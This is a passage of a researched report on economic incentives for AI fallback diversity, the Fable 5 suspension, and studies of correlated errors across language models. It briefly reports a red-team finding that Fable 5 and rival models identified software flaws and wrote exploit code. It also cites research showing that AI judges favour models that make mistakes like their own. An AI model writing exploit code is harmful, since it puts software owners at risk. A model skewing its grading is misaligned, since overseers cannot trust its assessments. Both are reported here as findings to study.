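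Kortum also doubted that the fear of being overtaken is what holds alternatives back. In Acemoglu's model, researchers avoid a crowded field because rivals will soon surpass their work. Kortum speculated that the opposite may be true of electric cars, because battery researchers learn from each other, so a field with too few of them makes little progress and attracts nobody new. If he is right, small grants spread over many alternative AI designs could achieve little, whereas enough money for one design might attract more researchers without further help.

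### How many approaches do firms explore?

Acemoglu's researcher knows what the alternative is, but often nobody knows which of many approaches will work. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) models how competing firms choose among approaches in that situation. Only one approach will succeed, each is equally likely to be the right one, and some cost more to try than others. Each firm picks a set of approaches to try. Every firm that tries the right one gets the innovation, because there are no patents, and the others get nothing, because firms can't learn from each other's research. In the main version, the innovation is so good that firms without it can no longer compete.

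Suppose two firms can try ten approaches to an innovation, which cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each approach has a 10% chance of being the right one. A firm gains 65 if it alone finds the innovation and 25 if both firms do, while society gains 95 either way. Both firms will try the two cheapest approaches, because a 10% chance of 25 is worth 2.5. Only one firm will try each of the next four, because a 10% chance of 65 is worth 6.5. Neither will try the remaining four, although three of them cost less than the 9.5 each is worth to society. The firms therefore have a 60% chance of finding the innovation, although society would benefit from paying for a 90% chance.

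In general, firms could explore too few approaches, or too many, since part of what a successful firm gains is business taken from its rivals. Letina proved that they always explore too few in a large class of markets where firms sell identical goods and look for cheaper ways to produce them. When an innovation drives out every firm that lacks it, even a monopolist charges less than it cost to produce the good with the old technology. Buyers then gain more than the rivals lose, and the innovator captures none of the difference.

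In this model, the two firms' duplicated work on the cheapest approaches has some benefit. It doesn't make the discovery more likely, but if the approach succeeds, both firms will have the innovation and their competition will lower its price. A merger reduces both duplication and the number of approaches that firms explore. Tougher competition reduces duplication but increases variety, because sharing an innovation becomes less profitable compared with being the only firm to have it.

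Firms with limited money may also duplicate work at the expense of variety. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2022) extends the model to firms that must borrow at a cost. When borrowing is expensive enough, two firms that pool their research can stop paying twice for the same approach and spend the savings on new ones. They may then be more likely to find the innovation while spending less in total. But when firms can borrow easily and compete hard, a joint venture explores fewer approaches than the two would separately.

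Using a model with different assumptions, Farrell, Gilbert and Katz showed the opposite result, that firms may spread their research over too many paths if they can pre-empt rivals. Letina's proof doesn't directly apply to AI developers, because their products differ in quality and style and they learn a great deal from each other.

The variety in Letina's model also differs from fallback diversity. Only one approach succeeds, so society never ends up with two different technologies that both work. Duplication provides a second supplier, which would help if the first withdrew its product, but the two suppliers would share any flaw in their common approach.

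### Is AI research getting narrower?

In an essay for the OECD, Mateos-Garcia and Klinger argue that AI research is vulnerable to two economic pressures that reinforce each other. The first comes from economies of scale. As more people use a technology, others develop tools, skills and data for it, which attracts more users. The second is a problem of collective choice. A team racing to publish or launch a product will usually get quicker results from the dominant method, even if the field as a whole would benefit from somebody trying another.

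Their evidence comes from an earlier study by Klinger and colleagues, who identified about 100,000 AI papers among 1.8 million scientific articles and measured the variety of topics in their abstracts. Variety grew from the late 2000s, then leveled off and began to decline in the mid-2010s, even as the number of papers rose fast. Companies had narrower research profiles than universities that published a similar amount, and papers with company authors got more citations. Several leading universities that often work with companies, including MIT and Stanford, also had narrower profiles than their size would suggest.

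Mateos-Garcia and Klinger concede that these figures don't show whether companies caused the narrowing, or whether it did any harm. Researchers may simply have stopped pursuing dead ends. The data also end in 2020. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) covers later years and finds that papers across computer science have become more similar in topic as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics have hardly changed. However, topics are only a rough guide to designs, because papers on different subjects may all use the same kind of model.

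Hardware is one reason a design can stay dominant. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available machines. Most of a Transformer's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do very well. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), this fit attracts investment and better tools until the design's dominance looks inevitable. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that chips built specifically for Transformers could sideline rivals such as text diffusion, which does not yet have efficient hardware.

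The Chinese developer MiniMax has given an unusually frank account of such a choice. In a standard Transformer, each word can draw on every earlier word, a method called full attention, which becomes very expensive for long texts. MiniMax had already released models that mostly used a cheaper method, but it went back to full attention for its M2 model. Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, gives several reasons:

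- The cheaper method had looked just as good on the usual tests, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning in several steps.
- Finding such weaknesses early takes so much computing power that it eats into the savings the method is supposed to bring.
- The software for running the cheaper methods was much less mature, so they left a lot of the chips' capacity unused.

The first reason is an ordinary difference in quality. The last two are examples of lock-in, in which a design keeps its lead partly because others have already invested in it. LMSYS (2025), an organization that develops software for running models, concluded that a new form of attention needs good tests, data and infrastructure all at once, which resembles Kortum's critical mass.

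In this case the lock-in didn't last. By May 2026 MiniMax was preparing a successor, M3, that pays attention only to selected blocks of text. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that M3 produces text 15.6 times as fast as M2 when working with a million tokens (words or parts of words). The savings in computing power gave the company enough reason to overcome the obstacles by itself. But M3 changes one part of a Transformer, and replacing the whole design would mean rebuilding far more.

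### Who pays for alternatives?

Investors do fund some research that is far from the market. In October 2026 Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory about a year old, raised $1 billion with no product on sale. It is looking for ways to train AI with much less data and computing power. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a growing group of such "neolabs", which do research before they build products. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March, and Flourish was reportedly seeking about $500 million in May for energy-saving AI inspired by the brain. Others raise smaller sums. Arlequin AI, a Paris company that wants to go beyond language models in analyzing large datasets, raised €28 million (Butcher, 2026, *France’s Arlequin AI raises €28m to build alternative AI architecture*).

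The leading developers raise far more. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic $65 billion in May, and together they received 43% of the world's venture capital in the first half of the year, according to Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026). Anthropic's round alone was close to a third of the second quarter's total, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The four alternative companies raised about $2.7 billion, including an earlier $180 million for Flapping Airplanes. That is 1.4% of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in those two rounds.

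That percentage is too uncertain to compare with the shares in Acemoglu's example. Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion in the third quarter, and another new laboratory has raised $1.2 billion in all (Rojas 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). If both are working on truly different methods, the figure rises to nearly 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend much of their money running models for customers, and they may study alternatives themselves. Even with an exact figure, we would not know whether another dollar would do more good in an alternative than in the main design.

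The sums show that investors will fund companies without immediate sales. But these companies mostly hope to sell cheaper AI, which has private buyers. Asher Spector, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, told Bloomberg that getting 10% more out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". None of the companies in these reports is raising money on the promise that its model will keep working when others fail.

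### Where AI departs from the models

AI developers rely less on patents than Acemoglu's inventors do, and rivals can often imitate a new method within months. Fast imitation reduces the reward for any discovery, but it doesn't necessarily favor today's technology. In the two-period example, the researcher always collects the first period's earnings in full. If copying destroyed half of those earnings too, today's technology would lose some of its advantage, and the alternative's share would rise from 3.8% to 10%. The planner would still choose 15.5%, because society benefits from a product even when it is copied. However, the example fixes the total amount of research, and real developers who expect to be copied may do less of it.

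A few large companies also do much of the research, whereas Acemoglu's model has so many researchers that someone else always makes the next improvement. A company that expected to make half of the later improvements itself would again give the alternative 10% in the example. Its size would give it more reason to protect its own long-term research, though Letina's result on mergers suggests that fewer companies would mean fewer approaches.

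The models also leave out the benefit that matters most for fallbacks, which is preventing a general breakdown. They count only an alternative's quality once it comes into use. If such a breakdown made an improved alternative worth twice as much to society after a switch, and its developer could not charge for the extra value, the planner's share in the two-period example would rise from 15.5% to 42%, while the researcher would still choose 3.8%. The actual size of this benefit depends on how differently the alternative fails, which neither Acemoglu nor Letina models.

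Research on a new method may not produce a separate system. Flapping Airplanes plans to sell other companies technology to make their AI cheaper, and it is writing software for the same Nvidia chips they use. If it succeeds, existing models could improve without giving buyers any more independent systems to choose from.

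## Does competition already supply enough fallbacks?

The main argument for leaving fallbacks to the market is that a hospital doesn't have to finance a second AI developer if other customers already keep one in business. Developers try to stand out from their rivals, followers catch up with leaders, and the hospital can switch to another developer's system when its usual one fails. If so, researchers could neglect some promising designs, as Acemoglu and Letina feared, without leaving buyers short of alternatives. This argument was partly tested in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

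### A game that rewards being different

People who write or draw with the same AI tool tend to produce similar work. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argued that competition counteracts this similarity. His example is the word game Scattergories, in which players might have to name a fish that begins with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. A player who sees a rival taking answers from ChatGPT therefore has good reason to consult another chatbot.

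In his model, each producer uses an AI tool to make one item, such as an advertisement or a picture. Items come in many types, and a producer who is alone in making type k earns its full value, dₖ. If C producers make the same type, each earns

dₖ / C^γ

where γ measures how much similarity hurts. At γ = 0 it doesn't hurt at all, at γ = 1 the producers share the value equally, and above 1 they also drag down each other's prices. Producers decide how often their tool makes each type, but only within limits. However they word their requests, the tool's ranking of types from most to least likely stays the same. Anyone who wants a different ranking has to switch tools.

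Suppose two producers can each make a type of product worth 3 or a type worth 2, and they split the value if they make the same one. If the rival makes the first type with probability p, a producer earns 3(1 − p/2) on average from the first type and 1 + p from the second. These are equal when p is 4/5, so at equilibrium each producer makes the first type four times out of five. Together they then earn 3.6 on average, compared with 3 if both always made the first type. If both use the same probability, the most they can earn together is 3.8 on average, when each makes the first type three times out of five. Competition therefore delivers three-quarters of the gain from variety that is possible under that condition.

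Raghavan proved that this pattern holds throughout his model. More competitors or a higher γ make output more varied, but never more varied than would be best for society. The shortfall has the same cause as in the farm game. A producer who switches to the less valuable type earns nothing for leaving its rival more room. As in the hiring games, when producers choose freely, the total is always at least half of the best possible.

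A weaker tool can survive in this market if it is good at something the leader neglects. Unless the leader ranks every type perfectly, some possible rival would win users from it this way once enough producers take part.

To check this, Raghavan had six small language models play Scattergories with 25 combinations of letter and category. Llama 3.1's favorite answer was valid 92% of the time and Phi-3.5's only 68%, so a single player should use Llama. But Llama had few other good answers. In larger games, a group that all used Phi scored more than a group that all used Llama, and when up to 15 simulated players could choose between the two, most chose Phi. In every pairing of the six models, both kept some users once enough players took part. Rewording the question was no substitute for switching models, because across 33 combinations of prompt and settings for each model, a standard clustering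 program could still sort the answers by model. Similarly, when four image generators competed to match real app icons, the most accurate one could not drive out the rest.

This helps explain why several developers can stay in business when one has the best test scores. But it gives a hospital no reason to differ from other hospitals. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. If a teacher's problems work just as well when another teacher sets the same ones, neither has a reason to vary them. The same is true of hospitals that read mammograms. Raghavan also concedes that variety may benefit people whose interests never affect producers' earnings, and his measure of welfare leaves those people out.

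The game therefore only indirectly supports the claim that competition supplies enough fallbacks. Copywriters and illustrators who want to stand out may keep several developers in business, and a hospital can then turn to one of them in an emergency. This works if a model that stays on the market because of its distinctive style also reads scans well and runs in a different data center from the hospital's usual system.

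### How cheaply can followers catch up?

Raghavan's producers choose among tools that already exist. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask whether enough companies can afford to build them. They are responding to legal scholars such as Tejas Narechania, who fear that AI is a *natural monopoly*, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Training a leading model is very expensive, but answering a question costs very little, so the company with the most users can spread the cost of training over the most people. Those users also supply data that might improve the model and attract still more users.

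Goldstein and Salib reply that only the best model is expensive. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a much stronger model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that the research now exists, so anyone can train a similar model for about the same price.

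Two trends lower costs for developers who follow the leaders. Training costs halve about every eight months, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. Performance also grows slowly with computing power, so a developer who accepts a slightly weaker model saves a lot of money.

Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue. They say developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, consistently match the best models of six months earlier. They cite a November 2024 Time article for that figure, so it is old, and the gap can change quickly. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because a hospital would usually prefer a model that is a year behind to no model at all.

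They also doubt that popularity protects the leader. Developers now improve models largely by having them practice on problems with checkable answers, which makes users' data less important. The market is also big enough to pay for several training runs. They roughly estimate that OpenAI spends $1 billion on training and about $5 billion on answering users, and earns more than $10 billion in revenue. Customers who prefer Claude's manner but trust ChatGPT's mathematics may pay for both. They suggest that even if a natural monopoly emerged, the best policy might be to do nothing for now.

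No company has the frontier AI market to itself. Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as frontier companies, each of which has had a plausible claim to the best model in the past two or three years. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. A March report they cite put OpenAI's revenue at more than $25 billion a year, with Anthropic catching up.

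Revenue and user numbers are poor guides to fallback diversity. Suppose the leading system has half of all users and fails, and the only independent alternative is a rival with 5% of users. The rival is an excellent fallback for one hospital, but it would need 11 times its usual capacity to serve all of the failed system's users as well as its own.

Fierce competition may even make spare capacity scarcer. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 but have a profit margin of only 1%, about the same as American grocery stores. If machines made up half of such a company's costs, keeping 10% more machines than it normally needs would cost about five times its profit. It would keep this reserve only if customers paid extra for it. If it raised everyone's prices to cover the cost, it would lose business to rivals that kept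 no reserve.

A follower that catches up by training on the leader's outputs may inherit some of the leader's weaknesses, according to research on distillation. Goldstein and Salib are concerned with prices and quality, and for those purposes a close copy is as good as an original.

### Too much variety or too little?

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition produces the right number of varieties of anything. The economist Tyler Cowen contrasts two theories in *Do markets underprovide genetic insurance?*, a Marginal Revolution post about crops that a single disease could wipe out.

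One theory comes from Edward Chamberlin, who studied markets in which many companies sell similar but not identical products. A company gains some power over its price by being different, so companies create more varieties than buyers benefit from. Suppose a new AI model costs 10 to develop and would earn 12, nearly all of it from customers who now use a rival. If those customers gain only 3 from switching, the developer makes a profit of 2 while society spends 10 to gain 3.

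Michael Spence reached the opposite conclusion in papers from the late 1970s. A company can't collect everything a new product is worth to buyers, so it may not develop some products that would be worth having. Suppose three hospitals value a new model at 9, 5 and 2, and the developer has to charge them all the same price. The most it can earn is 10, by charging 5 and selling to two of them. If the model costs 12 to develop, the developer won't build it, even though it would be worth 14 to those two hospitals alone.

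Cowen thinks Chamberlin's effect is clearly the stronger one in today's food markets. He adds in the Marginal Revolution post that, given the risk of a crop dying out, a market of producers who try to be different may do better than one in which all sell the same thing. Chamberlin's theory also implies that each company ends up with fewer customers than it would need to reach its lowest cost per customer. Economists usually regard this spare capacity as waste, but it leaves room for more customers when a rival fails.

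A market can have both too many products and too few fallbacks. Cowen notes that the United States has moved toward growing uniform corn. A supermarket there can still sell dozens of breakfast cereals made from it. In AI, a company can create a new product by giving somebody else's model a new name and a set of instructions. Buyers will see one more choice, but an outage of the underlying model will stop both the new product and the original.

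Spence's problem is likely to be worse for fallbacks than for ordinary products. If a developer charges by use and a hospital needs the developer's model one day in a hundred, the developer earns 1% of what a daily user would pay. The hospital can solve this by paying a retainer for reserved capacity, as it might for an emergency generator, but it will pay only for its own protection.

### Companies that already use several models

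Some large companies do use AI models from several suppliers. Executives from Siemens, Renault, the telecoms company Orange and the software company ChapsVision told Reuters in June 2026 that they already used American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one source (Marchandon, *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). A Taiwanese account of the same interviews, 商傳媒's *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026), reports that Siemens uses models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Nvidia, among others, and that Renault works with Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, as well as using DeepSeek's models.

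Cost also gives companies a reason to use more than one model. Renault told Reuters that sharply rising AI bills were making it adjust its strategy, and Orange expected its managers to be obsessed with the cost of each token until the end of the year. A company that sends easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model ends up with two suppliers, even if it never thought about outages. The argument that competition already supplies enough fallbacks relies on side effects like this.

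Open-weight models have a further advantage as fallbacks, because their developers can't switch off downloaded copies. Orange compared running a Chinese model on its own machines to buying a painting in China and taking it home. According to 商傳媒, the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud said that Chinese models now dominate the open-weight market because American developers have turned to closed models. Europe's supply of new open-weight models therefore depends heavily on Chinese companies continuing to release them. If they stopped, existing copies would keep running but gradually fall behind newer models.

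Four companies that spoke to reporters at a trade fair don't show how common the practice is. Sacra's *Enterprises Adopt Claude for Redundancy* describes Claude as the usual second choice of large companies that don't want to depend on one supplier, which suggests the practice extends beyond Europe. But a company with several models doesn't necessarily have a fallback. If it uses Claude to write software and a Chinese model to translate, and has never tested the Chinese model on software, losing Claude will still stop its programmers.

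### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of trusted partners working on computer security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates below, and Bloomberg reported the executives' letter.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
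|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models. |
| June 12 | The US government barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. |
| June 14 | More than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban. |
| June 26 | The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. |
| June 30 | The government lifted the controls on both models. |
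| July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms. |

Anthropic cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service had to wait until somewhat after July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a timeline from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

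For most tasks, customers could go back to the older Claude models they had used the week before, the best of which was Opus 4.8. But a writer for the technology site ServeTheHome had to stop development work that had been going well with Fable 5, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it.

Security teams lost more, because the older models could not fully replace Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier that month, and many companies were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg that the ban gave them less time to find those weaknesses.

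Rival models could do some of what Fable 5 did. The government had imposed the ban after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the ban was pointless, but if its tests were sound, customers could have got that kind of help from at least two other companies.

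A rival good enough to replace Mythos completely might not have stayed available for long. An administration official told Axios that other models were no threat because they fell short of Mythos, and that any model at its level or above would have to go through the government (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI's next models, the GPT-5.6 family, went through a government preview before their wider release in July. For this type of failure, a somewhat weaker model was the safer fallback, because the best models were restricted for their strength.

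The model that came back in July was also more restricted. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter that blocks more requests about computer security and sends them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Some of Fable 5's users therefore kept using the fallback for part of their work after the ban ended.

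### Did customers change their arrangements?

Many people said companies should keep a backup model. The research firm Gartner, in *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy*, called reliance on a single model a "fatal liability" and told companies to budget for at least a minimal backup. In another note, Gartner judged that the suspension's immediate effects were limited and advised companies to design systems that can run on any developer's model.

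Reports from the following weeks describe interest more than action. Four days after the order, Gordon's *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026) suggested that the order could give a big boost to open models, including Chinese ones. Digital Today reported signs that companies were changing their strategies, and in July PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) found that their interest in open models was growing faster. None of these reports gives the number of companies that signed a contract with a second supplier or practiced a switch. Siemens and the other European companies had diversified before the ban, so their diversification was not a response to it.

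Some of the loudest warnings came from companies that stood to gain from them. In September, *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) reported that Michael Pelosi, an executive at the AI developer Cohere, was citing the suspension as a lesson for companies that rely on one provider. Cohere competes with Anthropic, but Pelosi could still be right, and rivals can help a market correct this dependence by advertising its dangers.

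Cost held others back. Karine Brunet, chief operating officer of the consulting company Capgemini, said that European cloud services can cost up to 40% more than the alternatives, according to Euronext. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes businesses that opposed a push to buy European AI because they thought isolation would make them less efficient. Suppliers may have moved faster than buyers. 商傳媒 reports that Capgemini told Reuters many AI providers were adapting their products to make European customers less dependent on remote access.

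### When the Pentagon gave up Claude

The US military could not go back to an older Claude model. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms letting the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose", because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), this required the military to stop using Claude and barred defense contractors from using it in government work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

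The Pentagon needed a developer that would accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. A contractor that had built Claude into software for both military and private customers had to either maintain two versions or replace Claude for both groups. Kahn covers the ban and the dispute behind it, but not how long the replacement took, what it cost or how well the new systems performed.

It does suggest that the Pentagon expected to manage without one of the leading developers, a decision that would have been much riskier if there had been only one leading developer. But the circumstances were favorable. The Pentagon made the decision itself and could choose when to announce it. Other developers had to absorb only the government's demand, because Anthropic kept serving its private customers. If Claude had failed for everyone, the military would have been competing with those customers for the other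 developers' machines.

### Why losing an established model would be different

Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days when Anthropic disabled it. No hospital had let radiologists go because of it, and no bank had rebuilt a department around it. Customers already had contracts for the older models and had used them that same week. Anthropic could presumably run the older models on the machines that had run Fable 5, so a capacity shortage was unlikely.

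Suppose a company gets work worth 100 a year from Fable 5 and could get 90 from Opus 4.8. Losing Fable 5 for 19 days would then cost it 19/365 of the difference of 10, or about 0.5. With no fallback, those 19 days would cost 5.2. If the company had relied on one model for years, lost it for good and needed six months to get a replacement working, the cost would be 50, not counting any difference in quality between the two models.

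The six months matter most in that calculation. People who have stopped doing a task may need retraining to resume it. Programs built around one model's behavior can malfunction with another, and someone has to find the faults. A company can prepare for much of this, but the return to Opus 4.8 required no preparation.

The June case provides little evidence about how quickly customers could switch suppliers if they had to. It was a hard test in one respect, because the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and customers had no notice. But Anthropic told them the same day that it believed the order was a misunderstanding and was working to restore access. Since there was a good chance that the model would soon be back, waiting made more sense than negotiating with a new supplier.

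For the same reason, we can't conclude much from the lack of clear evidence that customers changed their arrangements afterwards. If the company in the example expects such a ban once every ten years, protection against it is worth at most about 0.05 a year, less than almost any backup would cost. Protection against the permanent loss of an established model at the same odds would be worth up to 5 a year. A company that understood the difference would pay for a tested alternative to the model it depends on most and ignore the risk of temporarily losing a new one, but it would still consider only its own losses.

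## How much protection does another AI system add?

A second AI system gives a hospital little protection if it tends to be down whenever the main one is. A short formula converts the correlation between the two systems' failures, ρ, into days of lost service, but measuring ρ for a real pair of systems is much harder.

### What a fallback is worth

The reasoning comes from investing, where the protection a second investment adds depends on how closely its risks are tied to those of the first, as well as on its own quality. Someone who puts all their savings into one airline loses everything if it goes bankrupt. Splitting the money between two airlines lowers that risk, but high fuel prices could ruin both. A grocery chain would probably be a safer second choice, even if it were no sounder than the second airline.

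Suppose that each of two AI systems is down on a fraction p of days. If they fail independently, both are down on p² of days. More generally,

P(both down) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

This follows from the definition of correlation. If the two systems always failed together, both would be down on a fraction p of days, compared with p² if they failed independently. The correlation ρ is the actual excess over p² divided by this maximum excess, p(1 − p).

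The table applies the formula to a hospital whose main system and fallback are each down 2% of the time. With no fallback, the hospital would lose 7.3 days of service a year.

| ρ | Both down | Days lost a year | Chance the fallback is down when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.15 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.63% | 2.3 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 1.22% | 4.4 | 61% |
| 1 | 2% | 7.3 | 100% |

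At ρ = 0.3, the fallback still prevents more than two-thirds of the lost days. But the hospital loses about 16 times as many days as it would if the systems failed independently.

The last column is p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when failures are rare, so ρ is roughly the chance that the fallback will be down when the hospital needs it. This makes independence surprisingly valuable compared with reliability. An independent fallback that was down 31% of the time would protect the hospital as well as one that was down only 2% of the time but had a ρ of 0.3 with the main system.

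### Five systems that count as one and a half

Suppose a hospital asks n models to estimate a patient's risk of cancer and takes the average. Each estimate has a random error with variance σ², a standard measure of how widely the errors spread. If the errors are independent, the average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of models has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The effective number of systems is the number of independent models that would do equally well:

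effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent models. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.7 here. At a correlation of 0.3, five models count as about 2.3, and the limit is about 3.3.

The formula is about averages, but a fallback needs only one working system. With three or more systems, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose that three systems are each down 2% of the time and that each pair has a ρ of 0.3, so any two are both down 0.63% of the time. If the correlation comes entirely from one data center that all three use, adding the third system lowers the chance of a total outage only to 0.61%. If the systems share no single cause of failure but are all more likely to fail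 on some days than on others, the third system lowers the chance to 0.30% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of that situation.

A hospital that already has two systems should therefore find out why they fail together before it buys a third. If the reason is a shared data center, the third system needs to run somewhere else.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

A model can also fail by giving a wrong answer while it is running normally. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm had those of 71 models to 14,042 questions.

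When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time on Helm, which offers four options, and 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten.

More accurate models made more similar errors. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that this rose to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8, compared with 5 for the same increase in accuracy. A hospital that chooses the two most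 accurate models may therefore get a pair that often makes the same mistakes. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. They are more relevant to whether people notice errors. If two models misread a scan in different ways, the radiologist at least has their disagreement as a warning, whereas the same wrong answer from both looks like confirmation.

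An older measure, error consistency, is closer to ρ. It is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect by chance. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so c_exp is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 88% of questions, k is 6/18, or one third. For two equally accurate models, k is exactly ρ. In this example, both are wrong on 4% of questions instead of 1%.

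*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure. Its version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made clearly more similar mistakes. A preliminary analysis also suggested that using a different architecture, such as Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, may not be enough to make models more diverse. If so, funding new designs would not by itself produce independent fallbacks, perhaps because developers train models of different designs on much the same data.

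The similarity also makes a second model less useful as a checker. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a larger model from Meta's Llama family. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

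Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so the models they tested are far weaker than today's. If errors kept growing more alike as accuracy rose, current models' errors would be more similar than these figures suggest, but newer training methods may have changed the pattern.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) reports more mixed results from 50 models given six prediction tasks, with the instructions worded four ways. The models resembled each other, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Even a single model's predictions changed somewhat with the wording.

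A simulation by Kim and colleagues looks more worrying. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank résumés for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' choices had been unrelated. But some of those applicants were probably a bad match for the job, and twenty careful human recruiters might have rejected them too.

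### Shared faults or hard questions?

The same doubt affects the test results, since models can fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose that no model misses any question in the easy half of a test, and that each model misses 40% of the hard half, independently of the others. Each model is then wrong on 20% of the whole test. Two models are both wrong on 8% of it, twice the 4% we would expect from their overall accuracy. Their ρ is 0.25, even though they have no defect in common.

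Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. Garg had also worked on the Kim study, and the new paper reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. Any correlation remaining after fitting this equation is agreement that ability and difficulty can't explain.

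The researchers found correlations at least as high as those in the earlier studies when they left out differences in difficulty. Including those differences shrank the correlations sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That could mean that the models are fairly independent, but the researchers had to infer how hard each question was from how many models missed it, which can hide correlation. In a second experiment, they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably share a lot of their design and training. The correlation nearly disappeared, because any question that all of these models missed just looked hard. It came back as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. Models that share a blind spot can therefore look independent if every model in the comparison has it.

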